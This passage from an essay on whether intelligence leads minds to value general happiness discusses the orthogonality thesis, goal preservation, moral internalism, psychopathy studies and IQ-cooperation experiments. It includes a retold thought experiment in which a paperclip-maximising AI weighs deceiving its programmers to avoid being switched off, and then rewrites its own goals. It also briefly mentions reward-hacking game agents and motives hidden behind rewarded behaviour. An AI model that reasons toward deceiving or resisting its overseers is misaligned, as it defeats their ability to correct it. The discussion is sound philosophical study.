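"Selfishness" is an odd word for the worker bee, who may die defending a hive in which she has no offspring. Heylighen can explain her behavior by counting her relatives' survival as part of her evolutionary success, but then natural selection can produce devotion as well as rivalry. Selection still gives her no reason to be devoted to everyone. If later workers became intelligent enough to know exactly what a drone feels as he dies, their inherited values would lead them to care about his pain only if caring had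 once helped their ancestors or their ancestors' relatives, or if some other evolved feeling happened to extend to him.

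## The view that intelligence does not settle final ends

On Darwin's account, the worker bee's feelings determine what she wants, and her intelligence only helps her get it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume had already made the same claim about every mind. He argued that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but cannot by itself supply an end.

Hume argued that reasoning can point a desire towards a better means, but the desire has to be there first. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts to find out how much he must pay to clear a debt. If he did not care about the debt, the total would not move him to do anything. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another matters to us only if we already care about one of them.

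Hume also thought that a desire, unlike a belief, cannot be true or false. Someone who wants a fruit because he believes it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it is sour, because reason has corrected his belief. If he knows exactly how it tastes and wants it anyway, there is no mistake to correct. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight uneasiness. His argument therefore allows a perfect reasoner to want either its own happiness or everyone's.

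Hume counted benevolence among the calm passions, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. But he denied that people love mankind merely as such. He thought they feel for a particular person or animal whose suffering they notice. A species with wide sympathies could still come to care about everyone who can feel, and intelligence would help it recognize who was suffering.

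Hume also made a separate point that is easily confused with this one. He observed that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that this gap makes it hard to argue an artificial mind out of its final goal, but considers it a weaker reason to expect the mind to pursue that goal amorally. A species might learn to avoid lying and cruelty while pursuing something unrelated to happiness. It would then be better to live alongside, but it would not yet value general happiness as an end.

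### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated end. An agent has an end only if it can use that end in making decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself. None of these rules out a brilliant species that is indifferent to suffering.

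Bostrom's main argument for the thesis is that an agent can search for good plans to achieve any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains ideas about AI, supports this with an example about people. If someone offered us a large enough reward for making paperclips, we could plan the work well and would still remember to grow food and eat. *Orthogonality Thesis* concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would not have to be confused or inefficient either.

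The thesis gains support from Hume, but Bostrom does not rely on him. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without a desire, a highly intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, might never form those beliefs, or might have a mind so unlike ours that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The first reply is limited, because a species with a weak wish for everyone's happiness would still value general happiness as an end, even if stronger wishes nearly always won.

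Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, ask what you could say to a machine that was about to turn your body into paperclips. If it had made an arithmetic error, you could point it out, as a friend might tell Hume's man that the fruit is sour. If it had made no error, you could save yourself only by showing that it would get more paperclips by letting you live.

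Bostrom was writing about artificial minds, and he expected evolved species to vary less. He would not be surprised if an alien cared about food, injury and its offspring, and he thought a social alien might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. None of these motives is a concern for general happiness, though some could grow into one. He also quotes Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and didn't consider what a giant insect would find attractive. People who expect any clever alien to pity those who suffer may similarly be overlooking that pity depends on the observer's mind.

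### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

The thesis leaves open whether becoming more intelligent tends to make an agent kinder. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways it might. An intelligent agent might act kindly because doing so benefits it, acquire a lasting kind disposition because having one is useful, or come to value others' welfare as an end in itself. They concluded that none of the three would reliably make an artificial mind kind unless people designed it with care.

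People benefit from being kind when others can reward them for it. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia article that Joshua Fox helped to write, mentions people who cooperate for an immediate return, for a good reputation or because their society punishes misbehaviour. These incentives all depend on roughly equal power, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed for the moss growers. In a talk, Fox gave the example of horses, which cannot monitor, reward or punish the people who keep them. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer who reviewed the talk, objects in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But campaigners do not defend horses out of fear of them. Their example suggests that people can also be kind because they value an animal's welfare for its own sake.

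A kind disposition can benefit its owner even when a particular kind act does not. Traders prefer a partner who would never cheat to one who would cheat whenever it was safe, so being the first sort of person helps if others can tell the difference. People's faces and habits reveal a good deal about them, and being trustworthy is often easier than faking it. But this would make a powerful species kind to weaker ones only if it acquired the disposition while it still needed others and kept it after it stopped needing them. A species that could hide its motives would do better to pretend, and one that had always been stronger than its neighbours would never have needed their trust.

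That leaves the possibility that a species comes to value kindness in itself. *Benevolence* accepts that humans sometimes change in this way, and credits Kant with describing it. But it considers the change unlikely in a very powerful artificial mind, because an agent that replaces its final ends will usually achieve its original ends less well.

Cannon doubts that a superintelligence would be so inflexible. People, animals and even ordinary computer programs have competing goals, and they act on different ones in different circumstances. But switching between existing goals does not create a new one. A hungry animal that stops eating to sleep has not acquired a new end. Cannon's point has more force for a species like ours, since people with conflicting ends sometimes revise them to make them fit together. If a species already felt some pity for other creatures, it might resolve the conflict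 in favour of pity, or it might learn to feel less pity.

### Why an agent would keep its ends

An agent normally has a reason to keep its present final ends, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still wants them later. Imagine an intelligent bee-like species that wants only honeycomb. If it keeps this end, it will build 1,000 cells. Its philosophers have developed training that would make every member want general happiness instead. The species would then spend most of its time helping other creatures, making them much happier, and would build only 200 cells.

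The bees have to decide before the training, when they still want only honeycomb. They decline because the training would leave them with 200 cells instead of 1,000. The philosophers can truthfully say that the bees would be glad of the change afterwards, but the bees don't want that gladness when they make the choice. Greater intelligence would help them foresee the loss of 800 cells more accurately.

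Now suppose that the neighbouring species can see what the bees want and will trade with them only if they value general happiness. The bees would still build 200 cells, and trade would bring in another 1,100, for a total of 1,300 instead of 1,000. Their desire for honeycomb therefore gives them a reason to stop wanting only honeycomb.

They might do better still by helping others just enough to look benevolent and building 500 cells in the remaining time. If the neighbours believe them, trade brings their total to 1,600, but if they are found out, they get no trade and have only the 500.

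| What the bees do | Cells |
|---|---|
| Keep wanting only honeycomb | 1,000 |
| Adopt general happiness, without trade | 200 |
| Adopt general happiness, with trade | 1,300 |
| Pretend, and fool the neighbours | 1,600 |
| Pretend, and get caught | 500 |

With a 20% chance of getting caught, pretending yields 1,380 cells on average, which is more than a real change of heart yields. With a 40% chance, it yields 1,160, which is less. The two are equally good when the chance is 3 in 11, or about 27%. Intelligence can affect the choice either way, since it may make the bees better at lying and their neighbours better at catching them.

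Miller and colleagues tell a longer story of this kind about a machine that wants only paperclips. Its programmers are frightened and may switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear, and that they would probably see this. It also considers pretending, but decides the risk of getting caught is too high. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its own code in case its earlier self hid something that would change it back.

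Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by ceasing to want it. In their example, a villain who can scan your brain will destroy everything you value unless you change your values. Merely acting as if you had changed them would not satisfy him. They think such a change will usually make sense only if it would serve the agent's old ends better, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its ends.

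They present this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any end can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker version, which says that each combination is possible in some environment. An agent far stronger than everyone around it would have little reason to change its ends, so the counterexample offers weaker creatures the least reassurance when they are most vulnerable. The machine in the story extended its concern to humanity because frightened people could have switched it off, but it had no such reason to include mice.

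Concern for others that an agent adopts as part of a bargain may not last, either. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that loves paperclips and a machine that loves thumbtacks. To trust each other, both agree to value the two equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. They agree, because by their new ends the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they will lose. The first machine has accepted two changes, each for a good reason, and now hates the only thing it originally wanted. Bees that had adopted concern for the moss growers might bargain it away in the same way, unless they had also made themselves unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse for the growers.

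Goal preservation applies only to changes that an agent foresees and can prevent. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. On Darwin's account, human sympathy spread largely through habit and example, without anyone deciding in advance that it should. A species could drift towards valuing general happiness in the same way. Bostrom also allows that an agent may want to have certain ends, such as compassion. But a species that wants to become compassionate already finds compassion appealing, and its intelligence does not explain why.

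### Possible ends and probable ends

Hume and Bostrom give good reasons to think that an intelligent species could lack concern for general happiness. This does not show that intelligence and final ends are unrelated in practice, because real agents may cluster in one part of the range of possible agents. A man of almost any height can in principle play professional basketball, and Muggsy Bogues did so at about 1.60 metres, yet most professional players are very tall. People sometimes conclude that intelligence and final ends are unrelated anyway, and the word "orthogonal" encourages this because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

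Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis as a claim about what is possible. In its most abstract form, the question is only whether a highly intelligent algorithm could exist for any given set of goals, not whether anyone could build it. Armstrong points out that someone who denies the thesis must also deny that anyone could build a general planning machine, one that could work out how to achieve whatever goal we gave it. If we asked such a machine how to produce the most honeycomb and connected it to equipment that carried out the plan, we would have an intelligent system devoted to honeycomb. This is a strong argument that such a system is possible, but it does not show how many evolved species would resemble it.

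Fox's talk, as Cannon reports it, argued more from probability. Human beings could survive in only a tiny fraction of the ways in which the atoms of the universe might be arranged, Fox said, so most complex goals would probably be bad for us. If a superintelligence picked its goal at random from all possible goals, we should expect to die. But species do not get their ends at random. Very few of the possible arrangements of atoms are birds, yet a bird's egg nearly always produces one. To estimate how many intelligent species value general happiness, we would need to know how their ends arise.

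Some of the processes that produce intelligence might also produce concern for others. Perhaps a creature can become highly intelligent only if others teach it as it grows up, and can learn from them only if it cares what they feel. Intelligence and sympathy would then usually occur together, even though a designer could separate them. Or perhaps understanding other minds well requires sharing some of their feelings. Neither suggestion contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Both would need evidence, and they explain concern for companions more easily than concern for every creature that can feel.

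Even if most highly intelligent species were benevolent, that would not show that intelligence had made them so. If 90 out of 100 highly intelligent species valued general happiness, but so did 90 out of 100 of their less intelligent relatives, intelligence would have made no difference. We would learn more by following one kind of creature as it became more intelligent and seeing whether its ends changed.

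### What competition selects

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace (2026) argues that competition would change such a creature's ends. Lumpenspace accepts that very strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but doubts that a mind able to improve itself would remain devoted to something as trivial as paperclips. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that useful drives, such as acquiring resources and becoming more capable, eventually become ends in themselves. Lumpenspace expects the most successful minds to value intelligence itself.

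Part of the argument is that a simple end takes work to maintain. Suppose the bees learn enough chemistry to make honeycomb out of plastic, and then learn to simulate it on a computer. They have to decide whether plastic or simulated cells count, and their original wish for honeycomb may not settle the question. Each advance in their understanding raises more such questions. Lumpenspace thinks that minds that must keep answering them would lose to rivals that aimed directly at becoming more capable.

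Even a small burden matters in a long competition. Suppose one lineage grows by 10% in each generation, while another of the same initial size grows by 9% because it spends some effort on maintaining its idea of honeycomb. After 500 generations, the first will be about 96 times as large as the second.

But the burden of preserving a final end might be too small to matter. A species that wants honeycomb can see that intelligence will help it get more, and can devote nearly all its resources to becoming more intelligent until it has no rivals left. Lumpenspace grants that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means, but replies that the agent must still keep its final end intact through every change in its understanding. How much of a burden that would be is an empirical question, and Lumpenspace offers no measurement. Lumpenspace does list findings that would count against the argument, such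 as capable AI systems that kept their original targets through large changes in how they understood the world.

A reader of the essay also objects that success need not require much intelligence. Ants do extremely well because they fit their surroundings, and huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answers that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is fair about ants, but it does not cover simple agents that multiply and change faster than we can respond.

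If the argument succeeds, it also works against general happiness. If the slower lineage loses its 1% by caring for moss growers who can give it nothing in return, it will be outnumbered 96 to 1 after 500 generations, exactly as the honeycomb lovers were. Lumpenspace does not claim otherwise, and accepts that a superintelligence might be entirely indifferent to whether human beings survive.

Competition could favour kindness where partners reward it. Miller and colleagues consider machines that struggle for scarce resources and die if they fall slightly behind. They illustrate the pressure with a story in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food, then offers to let the 70% of its people who have mutilated themselves most live without eating. Unless the citizens can agree on a limit, each has to go further than the others, until the survivors are barely better off than the dead.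 The machines similarly give up more and more of their original ends to become attractive allies. But machines want allies that care about their allies, so this pressure could make the strong deeply loyal to one another and leave the moss growers with nothing.

Selection also affects agents' motives only through their behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about training AI systems. Training favours whatever motives lead to the rewarded behaviour, and different motives may lead to the same behaviour. One species may deal honestly with its neighbours because it loves them, and another because it fears them. Competition gives neither an advantage as long as both behave identically.

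Cannon suspects that a civilisation must become more benevolent to survive the dangers of its own technology, and doubts that a superintelligence could last without responding to the pressures that made humans kinder. But a species might learn restraint only to survive, an objection that also applies to Baum and colleagues' suggestion that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves. Such a species could spare neighbours able to build terrible weapons and still farm creatures that pose no threat to it.

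Competition might also end before it has changed anyone's values. A single species could defeat all its rivals while it still wanted honeycomb, and then prevent new ones from arising. Lumpenspace calls this the crux of the disagreement, and answers that staying in control would demand constant thought, because the species would have to repair itself, watch its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. But the bees could do all this for the sake of honeycomb. With no partners left to impress, they would have no reason to adopt another end. If the winner happened to value general happiness, it would have as much reason to keep that end as the bees would have to keep theirs.

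## Whether knowing what is good changes what an agent wants

The bees who wanted only honeycomb turned down training that would have made them want general happiness. Suppose their philosophers now prove beyond reasonable doubt that general happiness is good and that every bee ought to promote it, and every bee understands and accepts the proof. A bee's choice between building honeycomb and nursing a sick creature of another species then depends on whether accepting the proof has given her any wish to help.

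Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. On this view, a bee who feels no pull towards nursing hasn't really accepted that she ought to nurse. Externalists deny this. They think a bee could sincerely accept that she ought to nurse, feel no pull towards it, and build honeycomb instead. When people do act on their moral judgements, externalists explain it by a separate desire, such as a wish to do the right thing.

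That separate desire might not make the bees value general happiness as an end in itself. If they want to do whatever is right, and learn that nursing is right, they want their patient to recover only because morality requires it. They would stop nursing if a better proof showed that they should build honeycomb instead. Michael Smith made a related objection to externalists in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thought that good people care directly about their friends and children, not only about doing what is right.

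### What internalism would add to moral realism

Moral realism alone does not count against the orthogonality thesis, because a species could discover the moral truth without wanting to act on it. It would count against the thesis if it were also true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truth and that whoever knows it will act on it. Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

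Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

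Internalism as defined here also implies only some motivation, and as Bostrom pointed out, a stronger desire could override a motivating belief. Suppose that accepting the proof gives a bee 1 unit of motivation for each creature she can cure, while each new cell of honeycomb gives her 10. If she can either cure five creatures or build one cell in a morning, she builds the cell. If she could cure eleven creatures in that time, she would cure them instead.

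Many internalists hold a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. They allow that a severely depressed man may sincerely judge that he ought to visit a friend and feel no wish to go. They claim only that such judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Neither condition helps much with another species. A psychologically normal bee may care about nothing except honeycomb. And limiting the claim to rational agents leaves open whether an agent who knows what is good and doesn't want it is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about.

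### Whether a mind can judge its own ends

Müller and Cannon argue that an intelligence able to think about anything should be able to think about its own ends. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear such a machine expect it to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But they do not expect it to work out that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would reach the first two conclusions but not the others.

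Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which an intelligent agent might keep a bad end. It might be unable to reflect on its ends, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They answer that human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. If someone's upbringing had left her wanting only to count grains of sand, she could still come to doubt that this was worth doing.

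Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its ends, though he leaves open how often it would. He doubts that it would revise them, because of goal preservation. If a machine that wants paperclips asks whether healthy ecosystems would be a better end, its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

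Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon confuse being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", an intelligent Go machine will see that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the choice makes no difference to the game. If "better" means "produces more pleasure and less suffering", the machine may agree that sparing humanity is better but see no reason to care.

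The two sides make different assumptions about rationality. Häggström assumes that an agent can judge a proposed end only by the ends it already has. Müller and Cannon assume that it can use some further standard, but they do not say what the standard is or why every mind would accept it. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because he assumes that an intelligent machine could have paperclips as a stable final end. That assumption would be false if understanding the moral truth changed every agent's ends.

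The human example gives Müller and Cannon less support than they need. The woman who counts sand also gets hungry, lonely and bored, and she probably likes some people. When she asks whether counting is worthwhile, she can weigh it against these other concerns. Her change of mind shows that a creature with many ends can use some of them to criticise another, but not that a creature with only one end could criticise it without any others to judge it by.

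Häggström thinks people try out different goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine clearly knows what it wants. His closest human comparison to the machine's dedication is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts badly want to stop wanting the drug. Such an addict has conflicting ends, and recovering would not mean he had become confused about what he wanted.

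In a picture of the disagreement that Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström, all possible ends are places on a map, and a mind moves between them as it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, minds can settle almost anywhere. If the moral truth motivates everyone who understands it, they all settle in the same place. There could also be a limited number of places to settle, with a mind's starting point determining which one it reaches. Humans and bees might then both reflect for a million years and still have very different ends.

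### Ends that leave questions open

The philosopher Steve Petersen accepts much of what Bostrom says about intelligent machines but thinks it gives more reason for hope than Bostrom allows. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he looks for the further standard in the agent's own reasoning.

Petersen starts from the fact that most ends are vague. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap when used, and whether something is a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip. Lumpenspace raised similar questions about plastic honeycomb and concluded that minds with such ends would lose to their rivals. Petersen concludes instead that these minds would have to reason about what their ends are.

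Petersen calls one obstacle "Hume's dilemma". If an agent changes a final end because it fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real end all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing.

Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which means making one's beliefs and wishes fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. His example is Scrooge, who comes to prefer good cheer to money. Even if Scrooge had always wanted happiness, that end was too vague to guide his choices until he had worked out what happiness consists of. In cases like this, it is hard to separate choosing a means from settling what one's end is.

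Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards impartiality, beginning with an agent's concern for its own future. Bostrom allows that Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational in some deep sense, but thinks he could still be excellent at planning. Petersen disagrees, and borrows a version of the example from Sharon Street in which Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. She is not planning well if she has to plot against herself, so Petersen infers that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves.

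If a machine can copy itself, it is unclear which later minds are its later selves. It will plan for any copy or descendant that carries on its project. Petersen thinks it will also see that it is carrying on the project of its designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that could hold paper. The designers' goals are connected with other people's. The machine will find no sharp line between its own goals and everyone else's, so it will try to make them all fit together, which Petersen thinks is more or less ethical reasoning.

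As the first part of this argument claims, an intelligent species would probably have to think about what it wanted, and might change as it did so. But the step from its own goals to other people's does not follow. A copy carries on the bees' project because it wants honeycomb too. A moss grower does not want honeycomb, so the bees can easily tell it apart from their descendants.

Knowing why it was given its ends need not change what an agent wants either. Suppose a woman's parents paid for violin lessons because they hoped she would marry well. She can know this, love the violin and have no interest in marriage. Similarly, a machine could understand why its designers wanted paperclips without sharing their purpose. An evolved species has no designers, and evolution, which gave it its ends, had no purposes for it to respect.

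Coherence also doesn't require kindness. Petersen mentions an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a Caligula who aimed to cause as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. The bees could likewise decide whether plastic cells count as honeycomb without consulting any other creature. Even a species that tried to reconcile everyone's goals would not necessarily be pursuing general happiness, because people can want things that make them miserable, and a newborn animal can suffer without having any plans.

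Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. He points out that several plausible claims are less plausible together. His summary has six steps, and if each had an independent 82% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right would be about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple ends. If someone specified the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, a machine might have nothing left to work out, and Petersen thinks we would then "still be in serious trouble".

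### Knowledge without a reason to change

Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its ends and that it might write better ethics papers than any human being. He denies that these abilities would give it a motive to become moral. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if every intelligent mind were superb at moral reasoning.

Dung's argument also relies on goal preservation, which applies equally to an agent that has learned the moral truth. The honeycomb bees could treat the philosophers' proof as just another useful fact, one that helps them predict what a conscientious neighbour will do.

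Human beings seem to revise their final ends, and Dung offers two explanations. The first is that our real final ends are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This would mean that a mother loves her child only as a means to something else, which is hard to believe. People on hunger strike also show that a moral conviction can override a basic drive, even while they still feel hungry.

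His other explanation is that machines differ from us. Developers can train an AI system to pursue almost any reward, however pointless, and it will get better at earning that reward without questioning it. Dung mentions video-game programs that learned to score points by going round in circles. He allows that intelligence and final ends might be independent in machines "but not in humans". This is a large concession when the question is about another species, because bees that evolved would not have a programmer's reward to maximise, and their ends might be as mixed and changeable as ours. Dung's argument therefore shows that an intelligent agent could know what is good without being motivated by it, but it gives less evidence of how often this would happen in evolved creatures.

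Dung answers internalists by granting the strong version of their view, that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it. He argues that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what intelligent beings will do. Philosophers would call a professor of ethics an amoralist if he gave excellent moral advice but never felt any wish to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist. She can say that he lacks the concept of wrongness that other people use, or that when he calls an act wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong.

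A machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". If the bees ignore the sick creatures, an externalist will say that they know what is good and do not care, while an internalist will say that they never really judged it good, but both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

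An internalist might reply that failing to make the judgement is itself a failure of intelligence, so a more intelligent bee would make it. But the internalist would then have to say what the bee cannot work out. If the bee can follow every argument, answer every question in ethics and predict exactly how the creatures will suffer, it may lack only the motive. Calling that lack ignorance gives us no reason to expect that a more intelligent bee would have the motive.

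### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths may be the real people most like the professor. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt and empathy. Clinicians usually measure it by scoring each person from 0 to 40 on a checklist, using interviews and the person's records.

Sumner thinks psychopaths lack a cognitive ability. If he is right, their indifference to others is a gap in their intelligence, and they are not a counterexample to his view that more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, also cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other.

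Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, concluded the opposite. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would serve a greater good, and said whether he would do it. The harm was impersonal in seven dilemmas, such as switching a runaway trolley onto another track, and personal in the other 14, such as pushing a man off a footbridge.

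All three groups said yes to impersonal harm more often than to personal harm, and Cima and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. If the groups really answered alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 81% of the time. A standard stress test significantly raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would help other people, the psychopaths' approval rate was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the other groups'. The men also said what they would do, which is not the same as saying what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated the two, and its title states the result. An externalist would expect such a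 gap between judgement and choice, but Cima and colleagues did not measure it. They inferred that psychopaths "don't care" from their crimes and weak emotional responses.

These men were not highly intelligent either. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only seven of the psychopaths, who averaged about 82, compared with about 93 for 13 of the other offenders. The difference was not statistically significant.

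A second kind of test measures whether people can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is wrong only because of a social rule, while hitting the waiter would be wrong whatever the rules were. In earlier studies, psychopaths tended to treat the two kinds of act as equally forbidden. They may have been unable to tell the difference, but offenders might also have condemned everything to make a good impression.

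Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, ruled out the strategy of putting every act in one category by telling participants that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts.

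*Psychopaths and blame* reports that prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did worse at sorting acts into categories, and that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. It also notes that telling people how many acts belong in each category makes the task easier, and that clever people can learn how others use the word "moral" without sharing their concern.

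These results give Sumner some support, because prisoners with duller emotions seemed to find the distinction harder. But the results also count against him, because intelligence helped prisoners sort the acts correctly, while their overall level of psychopathy made no detectable difference. A clever psychopath could therefore do very well on the test without being any less psychopathic.

Other evidence suggests that both knowledge and concern are involved. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American participants whether they found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. Even a correct answer may not show much understanding. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* notes that the law in many places distinguishes knowing that an act is prohibited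 from appreciating that it is wrong. A psychopath who says that murder is wrong may only be repeating what others say, as the internalist suspects the professor is doing.

A third experiment tested empathy directly. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched film clips of emotional contact between two hands, and while they experienced similar contact themselves. When watching the clips, the psychopaths showed weaker activity than the comparison group in the brain areas that responded to their own experience of contact. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

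The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the psychopaths simply lack the ability to respond to other people's feelings, although a brain scan cannot show that they felt sympathy, let alone that they would have helped anyone. They seem able to do much of what others do when asked, but less inclined to do it unprompted. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which psychopathic people responded to emotional information when they paid attention to it but did not appear to use it in later decisions.

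Sumner could answer that noticing other people's feelings without prompting is a cognitive ability. Attention is part of cognition, and someone who never notices distress will miss facts that matter to other people. But he would then need evidence that intelligence makes people notice feelings unprompted, and none of the three experiments tested whether more intelligent psychopaths care more about others. If the members of a species could turn empathy on and off at will, they would lack no ability, but they would still need a motive to turn it on when a stranger was in pain.

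## What human evidence shows about intelligence and moral concern

If intelligence by itself made minds care about everyone, we would expect more intelligent people to care more about strangers. But a link between intelligence and concern for strangers could have other causes. More intelligent people may help others because they expect help in return. They also earn more on average, so a $100 gift is a smaller share of their income. And parents who send a child to a good school may also teach the child to give to charity. The link would support a "yes" to this report's question only if it remained among people who were equally rich, had similar upbringings and had nothing to gain by helping.

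The association between higher IQ scores and less crime does not pass this test. Someone who plans well has better ways to make money than burglary and a clearer idea of the risk of getting caught, so he may never break into a house even if he doesn't care at all about the people who live there.

### Cooperation in repeated games

The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied 792 students at the University of Warwick. In one set of sessions they used an intelligence test to sort students into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, without telling them how. The students then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money against members of their own group. The table gives a player's points in each round:

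| | The partner cooperates | The partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| The player defects | 50 | 25 |

After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low-scoring group about 40%. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them more later.

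This looks like skill at earning points, and a second version of the game supports that reading. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one high-scoring session. The payoffs help explain why. At 75%, a player who cooperates until the partner defects earns more than one who always defects if at least 16% of partners also use that cooperative strategy. At 50%, at least 38% of partners must use it, so cooperating is riskier.

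A player who cared about both people's points equally would not need to make this calculation, because cooperating in any single round raises the pair's total from 62 to 96 if the partner cooperates and from 50 to 62 if the partner defects. Proto and colleagues also asked the students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and found no significant difference between the two groups. By contrast, students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated more from the first round, before they had learned anything about their partners, though most of this difference later faded.

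In a follow-up experiment reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. The stakes were small, but there was no sign that more intelligent people are especially considerate towards less intelligent people.

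### Moral judgement

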